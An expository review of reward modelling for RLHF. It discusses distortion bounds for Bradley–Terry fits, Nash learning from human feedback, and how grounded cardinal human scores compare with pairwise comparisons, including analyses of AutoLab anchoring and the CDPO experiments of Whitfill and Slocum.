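An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and on another prompt an answer worth 0.009 beats one worth 0.001 just as often. The difference in worth is 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.008 on the second, so choosing well matters a hundred times as much on the first, but the comparison frequencies don't show this.

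The ratio rule is also a Bradley–Terry model, but it uses the logarithm of the value instead of the value. In the usual version, comparisons don't determine the zero point on each prompt, which does no harm. Under the ratio rule, they don't determine a factor that multiplies all the values on a prompt, and this factor changes how much weight the prompt gets relative to the others.

Theorem 3.4 states that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from such choices, there are values between 0 and 1 for which the distortion is at least of the order of $|\mathcal{S}|$, the number of strategies. This is worse than the $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$ for error-free rankings, even though the algorithm has more information. The bounds differ because the earlier one also holds when the values on each prompt add up to 1, while Theorem 3.4 needs some harder prompts, on which every strategy achieves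 little.

If the values had to add up to 1, the ratios would determine them. With two strategies, a ratio of nine to one would mean values of 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem therefore depends on prompts having different, unknown scales. This is realistic for judged tasks, since a better answer about a medicine can be worth far more than a better birthday invitation.

### One judgement for most pairs

Recovering values from frequencies also requires knowing how often annotators choose each answer in a pair, and developers rarely collect repeated judgements of the same pair. In the InstructGPT data, one contractor ranked the answers to each prompt, so each pair had a single recorded choice. A reward model trained on many similar pairs can still learn that annotators usually prefer, for example, the shorter of two correct answers. But recovering values from those pairs requires assuming that $k$ is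 the same for all of them, which a single judgement of each pair can't confirm.

Even when several annotators judge the same pair, many prominent systems reduce their judgements to a majority vote before training, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). An answer that wins 51% of the votes then counts the same as one that wins 99%. The developers discard the minority votes as noise, although the argument for recovering values depends on that noise.

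Large differences would be hard to measure even with many votes. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a $k\,\Delta u$ of 4.6, and a win rate of 99.9% to 6.9. A hundred judgements would contain about one upset in the first case and probably none in the second, so distinguishing them means counting very rare choices. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that as $k$ grows, choices follow the order of the values more reliably, until in the limit they no longer reveal how strong a preference is. Better annotators therefore make this method of recovering values less practical.

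### When people disagree

So far, we have assumed that the people making noisy comparisons share the same values. In practice, some of the variation in the data comes from disagreement. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose because of this disagreement. They consider a single prompt with $m$ possible answers. Each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses one answer over another with probability $\sigma(k\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta u$ is the first answer's value to that user minus the second's. All users have the same $k$, which the paper writes as $\beta$. Distortion is defined as before, except that the average is now over users.

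If one person judged every pair many times, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's values up to an added constant. But when many users each judge one pair, only the average frequencies are available. Because the logistic curve is nonlinear, very different populations can produce the same averages.

For example, suppose $k$ is 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority chooses its favourite almost every time, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time because a difference of 0.1 is barely noticeable. Overall, users choose the special answer in about half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie among themselves, so choice frequencies alone don't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though its average utility is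 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues turn this construction into a lower bound. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when the number of answers is large. They also prove that the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this expression, as long as no penalty keeps the policy near its starting model. The table gives both for three values of $k$.

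| $k$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $k$, the distortion of RLHF is at least about $k$, twice the best possible guarantee. None of these bounds grows with the number of answers, unlike the bounds for error-free rankings. So noise helps, provided it follows the logistic curve and everyone has the same $k$.

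Asking each person slightly more could help further. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three answers, are enough to identify the different types of user, under certain conditions on users' values. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. But this extra information helps only if the method uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF when each person makes several comparisons.

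### Why the starting model matters

RLHF can do much worse once it includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$. They analyse a fixed limit on the drift, which they show is equivalent to the penalty.

Their proof uses three answers, a, b and c. Almost all users like c best, and c appears in nearly all the comparisons. But the starting model almost never writes c, so the limit on drift from that model leaves the policy to choose between a and b.

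Let $k$ be 10, and let 3 users in 10,000 value b at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, 0.035% of the time against 0.027% for a, because its few supporters almost always choose it over c. If comparisons with c are common enough, they determine the rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. The policy therefore writes b, which has an average utility of 0.0003, when it could have written a, which has an average of 0.1.

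The ratio is more than 300, but it depends on a difference between two tiny frequencies that no realistic dataset would measure reliably. The loss in average utility is only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the example shows convincingly that a reward model can be accurate where it has data but misleading about the choices the policy has to make.

### Nash learning from human feedback

An alternative is to train on the preferences without first converting them into a reward for each answer. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and a model of human preferences estimates which answer people would choose. Training looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time:

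$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In practice, the policy approaches the equilibrium by playing against versions of itself. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the equilibrium without a penalty is to always give that answer. Sometimes no such answer exists, because a majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A single reward per answer can't represent this cycle, but the equilibrium can be a mix of the three answers. If the majorities are all the same size, each answer appears a third of the time.

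Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning exactly achieves the best guarantee in the table, with or without a limit on drift and whichever answers the annotators compare. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For utility differences between 0 and 1, the logistic curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is $k/4$, and its average slope is $\sigma(k)-\tfrac12$. A policy can win half its comparisons with a lower average utility only because the slope varies, and the ratio of the two slopes limits how much lower the average can be. With $k = 5$, the ratio is 1.25 to 0.493, or 2.53.

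This guarantee doesn't remove the problem of choosing between prompts. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and assume the policy can do whatever is best on each, which leaves out the constraint in Zhao and colleagues' argument. With error-free comparisons in the three-prompt example, A beats both B and C on two of the three prompts. Nash learning would therefore choose A however much C was worth, just as RLHF did.

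The same mathematics can cover many prompts if each pair of user and prompt counts as a separate voter. Gölz and colleagues do this for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Without any limit on drift, RLHF and the website's ranking use the same Bradley–Terry fit, so the top-ranked model could be about $k$ times less useful on average than another. But this extension only works if $k$ is the same for every user and every prompt, whether the error at stake is a misspelling or a wrong dose.

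### The defence of RLHF

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argues that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply keeps the assumption that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, and analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where any reward beyond a set limit counts as the limit. It attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the starting model writes.

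The mismatch enters the bound as $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. If an answer is 100 times as common in the data, the logarithm is 4.6. In a representative range of penalty strengths, Oko and colleagues find a distortion of

$$\tilde{\Theta}(kB)$$

The upper and lower bounds therefore both grow in proportion to $kB$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are identical, the distortion is of order $k$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left that case open.

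A developer should therefore collect comparisons of answers that the starting model would write, and be careful with comparisons of another model's answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further than its own bound in its summary for general readers, which states that RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model" when the distributions match. This is reasonable for small $k$, but when $k$ is 10, even the best method can guarantee only a fifth of the achievable average, so a method can be close to the best available and still produce a model far from the best possible.

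Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues tested several methods on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results with separate ratings. The worst distortion among several groups of people averaged 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for their own method, which can serve different answers to different groups. Four coffees are a much easier problem than a research report. The simulated choices followed the logistic curve by design, so the experiment didn't test whether real choices do. The researchers could measure the loss only because people had given numerical ratings.

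### When the right order is enough

In *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (ICLR 2025), Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model doesn't need to recover values. It only has to put answers in the right order, they argue, so a developer could replace the Bradley–Terry model with any classifier that does this well. Their experiments cover over 12,000 set-ups.

For some uses, only the order of the rewards matters, such as when a system writes 16 answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that, in training on one prompt without a penalty for drift, two sets of values that rank all the answers in the same way lead to the same best policies. This is no longer true in general when there is a penalty.

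This is because the penalty makes the policy spread its probability over several answers, according to the size of their rewards. Suppose the starting model writes three answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1/3. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the best policy writes the three answers 56%, 41% and 3% of the time. With rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same but the percentages are 90%, 6% and 4%.

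The size of the differences also affects how well training works. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can hamper training, no matter how accurately it ranks answers, if its rewards for the policy's answers vary too little. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly, but the policy gains very little reward by favouring the good one. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which enlarges such small differences but also gives a trivial difference on one prompt as much weight as a serious one on another.

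The right order is therefore enough for choosing among answers to one prompt but, as the example of the medicine and the invitation showed, not for deciding which prompts a model should do better on when that means doing worse on others.

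## What makes a human score grounded

Zhao and colleagues never define the "grounded human scoring" they call for in their abstract. In the main text they discuss only cardinal data, such as a flag on especially poor answers or a statement of how strong a preference is. They say these signals must be an effective proxy for true utility, but leave open how to design and calibrate them.

Cardinal data alone would not be enough to compare improvements on different prompts. Suppose a rater scores a charming birthday invitation 7 out of 10 and a clumsy one 4, then scores an answer with the right dose of a medicine 7 and one with the wrong dose 4. An algorithm trained on these scores would treat the two improvements as equally valuable.

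A grounded score is tied to something outside the comparison, so that a point means the same gain in value on every prompt. It can describe a single answer or the difference between two. This definition is an interpretation of what Zhao and colleagues' argument requires, not their own.

### A common unit without a common zero

Suppose a developer is choosing between model P, which writes better research reports, and model Q, which writes better stories. A person scores both models on one report prompt and one story prompt, and the developer adds up each model's scores.

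| Scores | P: report | P: story | P: total | Q: report | Q: story | Q: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 added to each story | 8 | 103 | 111 | 5 | 105 | 110 |
| Story scores doubled | 8 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Adding 100 to both story scores leaves P one point ahead. Doubling them puts Q ahead, although the order of the answers on each prompt hasn't changed.

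The same is true for any number of prompts. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of prompt $x$ and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$. If a rater stretches the scores on each prompt by a factor $a(x)$ and adds $b(x)$, the average score of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\sum_x p(x)\,a(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\,b(x)$$

The second sum is the same for every policy, but the factor $a(x)$ changes how much each prompt counts. This is why the condition that Whitfill and Slocum prove lets the scores' zero point vary between prompts but requires the same factor, and so the same unit, for every prompt.

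A measured difference can therefore work as well as an absolute score. If a rater says that P's report is 3 points better than Q's and P's story is 2 points worse, the developer knows that P is ahead by 1 point overall. The rater doesn't have to decide how good any of the four texts is.

The zero does matter if the model can influence how many scores it receives. Suppose people score every reply in a conversation and training maximises the total. If all the scores are positive, the model gains by prolonging the conversation, and adding 100 to each score increases that gain. The derivation assumes a fixed set of prompts with one scored answer each, so it does not cover this case.

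### Four demands on a score

The derivation implies that a rater must mean the same thing by a point on every prompt. If a point on a story is worth half as much to her as a point on a report, her scores contain the doubling that put Q ahead.

Most projects have many raters, so the raters must also agree on the unit. Suppose one rater's score differences are always twice as large as another's. If the developer assigns prompts at random, every prompt is equally likely to get the first rater, and the discrepancy is only noise. This noise is tolerable because, in Zhao and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy given enough noisy observations of utility. But if the first rater scores all the stories, the differences between stories count double. This is a serious risk for judged tasks, because a developer will want doctors to score medical answers and editors to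 score fiction.

Training also requires a stable scale, but raters may become stricter as they get used to the better answers that training produces. If a rater takes one point off every answer, this does no harm as long as she scores the answers to each prompt at about the same time, because the scale's zero moves but the differences between answers stay the same. A change in the scale's unit is worse. This can happen when the scale has a highest mark, because once an answer has received that mark, further improvement can't raise its score.

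The last requirement is relevance, which means the score has to track the outcome that matters. Word count meets all the other requirements, since a hundred words is the same amount of text on every prompt, all raters can agree on the count, and the scale has no upper limit. But it would be useless as a score, because a model trained to maximise it would write endless reports.

### When scoring works better than comparing

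Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how much faster and more accurately people compare than score. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. Others saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher number.

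| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
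| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error there is how often people disagreed. Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. The distance task shows that a common unit doesn't help much if people can't judge the quantity. All the participants were in the United States and presumably knew what a mile is, but the order implied by their estimates was wrong almost half the time.

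A number can still contain more information than a choice, so Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method recovers the actual values. They repeatedly drew five people from each group and combined their judgements. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error for distances, 0.168 against 0.330, and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, scores gave a slightly smaller error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the difference is much smaller than the variation between draws.

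In this test, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, to imitate a user who already knows the range. The rescaling gave the comparisons a scale from outside and removed whatever the scores had shown about the size of the unit. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can recover the spacing of items of one kind. It doesn't show whether they can recover how many points on a report equal one point on a story, which a developer needs to know to choose between prompts.

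In the theoretical models that Shah and colleagues use, doubling the number of judgements halves the squared error with either method, so collecting more data isn't by itself a reason to choose one over the other. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives conditions under which each method has the lower worst-case error. These conditions depend only on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how widely the values range. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise first, on a few items whose true values are known. Nobody has true values for research reports or stories, so a developer would have to substitute something like an expert panel's verdict.

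### Five possible scales

None of the five scales in the table meets all four demands on every kind of task.

| Scale | Consistency across prompts | Agreement between raters | Stability as answers improve | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness from 1 to 5 | Weak | Weak | Ends at 5 | Limited to what the rater notices |
| Levels with described examples | Better if the descriptions fit every prompt | Probably better | Ends at the top level | Depends on the descriptions |
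| Money | Good for small sums | Poor, since incomes differ | Good | What the rater would pay |
| Hours of work saved | Good for similar work | Good if someone times the work | Ends when no work is left | Good for labour, poor for art and harm |
| Position between a baseline and a reference | Poor if the gaps differ in importance | Good if raters share both examples | Good unless capped | Depends on the examples |

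On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest difference a rater can record is 4 points and the smallest is 1, so getting the dose of a medicine right can count at most four times as much as the smallest improvement to an invitation. Whitfill and Slocum also object that the numbers on such a scale have no cardinal meaning, since a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. For training, it matters more whether a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that anyone who averages such ratings assumes the steps are equal, which nobody can verify.

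Even when the steps on a rating scale are equal, rounding can reverse which of two systems scores higher. Suppose every answer from one system is worth 3.4 to a rater, who records a 3. Half of another system's answers are worth 2.6 to her and half 3.6, so she records 3s and 4s. The second system gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, although its true average is lower, 3.1 against 3.4. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* shows that this reversal can happen only when the two systems are close in average utility, so a large improvement won't be mistaken for a decline. Rounding could still distort training, which often depends on small differences between answers.

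The evidence on how people use rating scales is mixed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, received ratings across the entire scale. People may have no real preference about a routine greeting, so the order of the answers or a recent point of reference may determine their rating. Asking people to rate the same answer again later would help identify such cases.

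*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) reports that about 36% of its survey respondents said they wanted to use the response scale in a perfectly linear way, and that most of the others deviated only mildly. The remaining differences between people were largely idiosyncratic. This suggests that treating the steps on a scale as equal is often a reasonable approximation for one person answering one kind of question. It doesn't establish a common unit across people, because two people can both use a scale linearly and attach different meanings to its ends. *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) studies ratings that people give by marking a point on a line, and warns that differences in how they respond can distort comparisons between them.

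Describing each level should reduce these differences. In *What can be learned from satisfaction assessments?* (2020), a survey about people's cities attached a short description to each number, such as "My city is great and I enjoy living in it" for a 9. With these descriptions, respondents used a broader range of the scale. This makes answers easier to tell apart but not necessarily more accurate, and the survey didn't test whether people agreed on how far apart the levels were. For research reports, a developer could describe the levels by their consequences, such as "I would need to rewrite this" and "I could send this after an hour of editing". Descriptions that mean the same for a report and a story are harder to find.

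A scale in money doesn't need separate descriptions for every task. A rater who would pay \$2 for a better invitation and \$2,000 for the right dose can show that the second is worth a thousand times as much to them. Whitfill and Slocum, who asked raters what they would pay for improvements, assume that a person's utility is quasi-linear in money, which means that each extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have. This is plausible for small amounts, but \$2,000 is worth less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Also, a rater who doesn't know the right dose won't pay extra for it.

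Whitfill and Slocum suggest putting raters on the same scale by dividing each person's valuations by their standard deviation. This is harmless for a single rater, because it changes all her scores by the same factor. It can also work for several raters if each sees a similar mix of prompts. But suppose a doctor scores only medical answers, with a standard deviation of \$1,000, and an editor scores only invitations, with a standard deviation of \$2. After the division, a typical medical improvement counts as much as a typical improvement to an invitation. The scores no longer show how much more the medical improvement is worth, which was the reason for using money. GRPO loses similar information on each prompt when it divides by the spread of scores.

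An employer can check how many hours of work a model's draft saves by timing the job with and without it. This makes hours saved one of the best-grounded units for research reports and code. But an hour of a surgeon's time is usually worth more than an hour of a trainee's, so a developer who compares different kinds of work has to convert hours into money or something similar. Hours saved also can't distinguish between two reports that need no further work, even if one leads to a better decision, and they can't measure the value of a story that someone reads for pleasure, because it saves no work.

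### Anchored scores in AutoLab

Scoring a result by its position between two known results gives each task its own scale. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks. Each task has a working but deliberately poor baseline solution and a much better reference solution written by a person. The model tries to improve the baseline within a time limit and never sees the reference. A program measures the result, so the scores don't come from human judgement, but a rater could score a research report the same way by placing it between a hurried draft and an expert's report.

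For a measure $m$ where lower is better, with $m_B$ for the baseline and $m_R$ for the reference, the benchmark uses two formulas:

$$s_{\text{linear}}=\frac{m_B-m}{m_B-m_R}, \qquad s_{\text{log}}=\frac12\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

Both formulas limit scores to between 0 and 1. The logarithmic version is for tasks such as speeding up a program, where improvements can span orders of magnitude. In one such task, the baseline takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds, for a score of about 0.93. Any program faster than about 13 milliseconds would score 1.

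Xu and colleagues want these scores to make results comparable across tasks with different native units, and they average them to rank the models. But a point doesn't mean the same on every task. Matching the reference earns 1 under the linear formula and 0.5 under the logarithmic one. The same improvement can also earn different scores on two logarithmic tasks. Halving the running time adds 0.17 in the example above, but only 0.04 when the reference is 10,000 times as fast as the baseline.

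The unit also depends on the choice of anchors. One task is to train a language model with the lowest possible perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The task description puts the baseline at about 95 and the reference at about 23, while the paper's table of scoring anchors lists them as 25 and 18. A perplexity of 23 would score 1 with the first pair and 0.29 with the second, and a one-point drop in perplexity would raise the score about ten times as much with the second pair.

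Xu and colleagues also rank the models by how often each beats the others on the same task, which makes the result less sensitive to the scoring formulas. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has a higher average score than GLM-5 (0.45 to 0.43) but a lower win rate (0.53 to 0.57). The win rate avoids the problem of units because it ignores how large the differences are.

Anchoring human scores would supply part of what rankings leave out. In the earlier example with three strategies, the rankings didn't show whether the compromise was nearly as good as the best strategy or nearly worthless. A position of 0.9 on a scale from the worst strategy (0) to the best (1) would show that it was nearly as good. The position wouldn't show how much the gap between worst and best matters, which may be a lot for a prompt about a medicine and little for one about an invitation. The developer would therefore need one more judgement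 per prompt, the value of the whole gap between baseline and reference, and could multiply every position on that prompt by that value.

### Goods with no common measure

That last judgement is hardest when the answers differ in kind. Suppose someone asks for a poem for a grieving friend. One version is beautiful but makes death sound restful, and the other is plainer and safer. A rater might score beauty and safety separately and still not know how many points of beauty should offset a point of safety.

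Zhao and colleagues assume a single utility that combines correctness, readability, style and other qualities. They acknowledge that it may not always be measurable, but argue that no one can discuss which model is best without assuming it exists. Whitfill and Slocum derive such a utility from four conditions on the developer's preferences between models, and the poem makes two of those conditions harder to accept.

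One is completeness, which requires that the developer either prefer one of any two models or be indifferent between them. Philosophers test this by slightly improving one option. If the rater were indifferent between the poems, fixing one clumsy word in the plainer version should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent, and no single number for each poem can represent her attitude.

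The other is continuity, which rules out giving safety absolute priority. If no gain in beauty could justify any increase in the risk of a death, no finite exchange rate would be high enough. A developer who holds this view could set a limit on risk and maximise beauty within it, but any limit above zero accepts some risk in exchange for better poems and so also implies an exchange rate.

Training will impose some trade-off between scores even if nobody chose it. If a developer adds a safety score from 1 to 5 to a beauty score from 1 to 10, beauty can change the total by more than twice as much as safety can, merely because its scale is longer. It therefore seems better to choose the trade-off openly, even if the choice is partly arbitrary, than to let the questionnaire's format determine it.

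The developer must also decide how much each person's valuation should count. Suppose one rater would pay \$60 for the safer version and \$40 for the more beautiful one, while a poorer rater would pay \$1 and \$4. In dollars, the safer version scores higher, 61 to 44. If the developer rescales each person's amounts to add up to 1, the more beautiful version scores higher, 1.2 to 0.8. Adding dollars gives more influence to people with more money, while rescaling gives everyone the same influence however much they care about the choice.

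Whitfill and Slocum avoid adding up different people's preferences by taking the developer's preference as the one to satisfy. This simplifies the mathematics, but the raters who supply the numbers aren't the developer, and neither are the users or the friend who receives the poem. The developer could keep these roles apart by asking each group only for what it can judge. A psychiatrist could estimate each poem's risk, readers could rate its beauty, and the developer could set and publish the exchange rate between the two. A hospital and a poetry magazine could then use the same ratings with different exchange rates.

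## What experiments with human scores have found

If a common unit matters as much as the theory suggests, training on human scores should produce better models than training on comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum tested this with the money valuations they recommend, using preference tuning, which adjusts a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, rather than reinforcement learning. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers, trained reward models on each, and used the best one in reinforcement learning. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a small model to predict ratings and used its predictions as the reward in GRPO.

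### Asking labellers for a price

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, for about \$15 an hour. For each prompt, a labeller ranked two answers and entered the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The prompts and answers came from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset.

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements. In some rounds, the labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The labellers said that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing. If a choice takes a minute, that is about five extra seconds. The added cost is therefore little reason to avoid cardinal data, but five seconds is a short time to decide how much the right dose of a medicine is worth.

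To train a reward model on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

$$\hat r \in \arg\min_{r}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the amount the labeller would pay to get answer $y_i'$ instead of $y_i$. If the amount is 3 and the reward model scores $y_i'$ 1 point above $y_i$, the pair adds 4 to the loss. The pair adds nothing only if the gap is exactly 3, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

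Their Theorem 4.2 states that maximising this reward always selects the trainable model the developer likes best, provided the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers. Their Theorem 4.1 showed that no method restricted to comparisons can guarantee this. If each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, the amount they would pay equals the difference in value between the answers, so a reward model that fits every amount gets every difference right. Its only possible error is to score all answers to a prompt too high or too low by the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice between models.

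The proof assumes that labellers report the developer's own valuations without error. Random errors need not invalidate the result, because minimising squared error fits the average amount, which doesn't change if the errors cancel out. But errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If no labeller can recognise that a dose is correct, for example, they may all undervalue it, and more data will only make the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

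### Checks on the amounts

Whitfill and Slocum show two pairs of answers, one drawn at random from those with high valuations and one from those with low valuations. In the first, worth 6.34, one answer explains common data structures and the other is just the text "#NAME?". In the second, worth 0.13, both answers explain the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one is more formal and informative. It makes sense that the first pair has the higher valuation, but "#NAME?" is an error message from spreadsheet software, so the labeller probably put a price on a data-processing fault rather than a language model's mistake.

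After rescaling, the distribution of amounts has a single peak, and it has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is only indirect, because the model's assumption is about how judgements of the *same* pair vary, and the training data contain one judgement per pair. The distribution over different pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

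They also tested how well a tuned model could predict the amounts on pairs it had not seen. Training on the amounts gave a squared error 55.92% lower than training on the choices alone. A large difference could arise even if the amounts were noise, although they argue that the errors would then have been similar. Suppose the amounts are 1 or 3 at random. A model that always predicts 2 has an average squared error of 1, and a model that predicts 1 or 3 at random has an error of 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, although neither model's predictions are related to which improvements matter. A more convincing test would have compared the tuned model's predictions with a constant prediction of the average amount.

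The labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set of shared pairs. This figure probably measures agreement on which answer they preferred, not on how much they would pay. Payment works as a common unit only if labellers also agree on the amounts, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report how close those were.

### Choosing between two models

The first experiment is small enough for a person to judge whole models. It uses two models that give different answers to only three prompts, and training can only choose a mixture of the two models. Labellers compared and priced the answers to each prompt, and a labeller then said which model was better overall.

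Whitfill and Slocum compared DPO with a cardinal version, CDPO, which minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2$$

The better answer should become more probable relative to the worse one by an amount that depends on its price. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the odds of writing the better answer instead of the worse one rise about sevenfold for a rescaled price of 0.2 and almost 150-fold for a rescaled price of 0.5.

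With only three prompts and two models, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, and CDPO favours the model whose wins are worth more in total. For example, if a labeller would pay \$5 for model 1's answer to one prompt and \$1 each for model 2's answers to the other two, DPO favours model 2 and CDPO favours model 1.

CDPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. The methods agreed in 353 cases, so counting wins usually led to the same choice as adding up prices. In the 48 cases where they disagreed, CDPO succeeded 44 times and DPO 16 times. Both methods succeed when the labeller has no preference, so the overlap in these totals implies 12 ties. Excluding those ties, CDPO chose correctly in 32 of 36 cases.

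This is the study's most direct evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts. But it isn't clear whether the same person set the prices and gave the overall verdict. If so, some labellers may have just added up their own prices to reach the verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results, which increases the risk that part of the gap is luck.

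### Full training runs

The next experiment used simulated judgements to tune a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. A reward model scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. CDPO used the difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. The same reward model then scored the tuned models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO improved on the starting model's average score by about 50% more than DPO did, and its advantage was largest on pairs with a wide gap in score.

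The "ground truth" was a learned estimate of human judgement, an existing reward model that Whitfill and Slocum had trained further on CardinalPrefs. CDPO learned from this model's exact scores, and the same model later graded it. The experiment therefore shows that CDPO can use good scores, but it can't show that people can provide them. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, and Whitfill and Slocum conclude from this that CDPO would outperform DPO even with a tenth of the data. Those step counts support a figure of about a seventh, and only for scores without noise.

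The final experiment repeated the training with the human judgements in CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table show how often the tuned model favoured the answer that the labeller had preferred, on pairs held out from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference between the paired answers and classified it as substance or style. The last row shows the tuned model's wins against a GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model judges the answers.

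| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| All pairs, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where the labellers would pay more and worse on style, which fits the theory that it gives up small improvements to secure large ones. But the unweighted rate barely changed, and for both methods it is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Neither model had learned much about which answers people prefer, so there was little to trade off.

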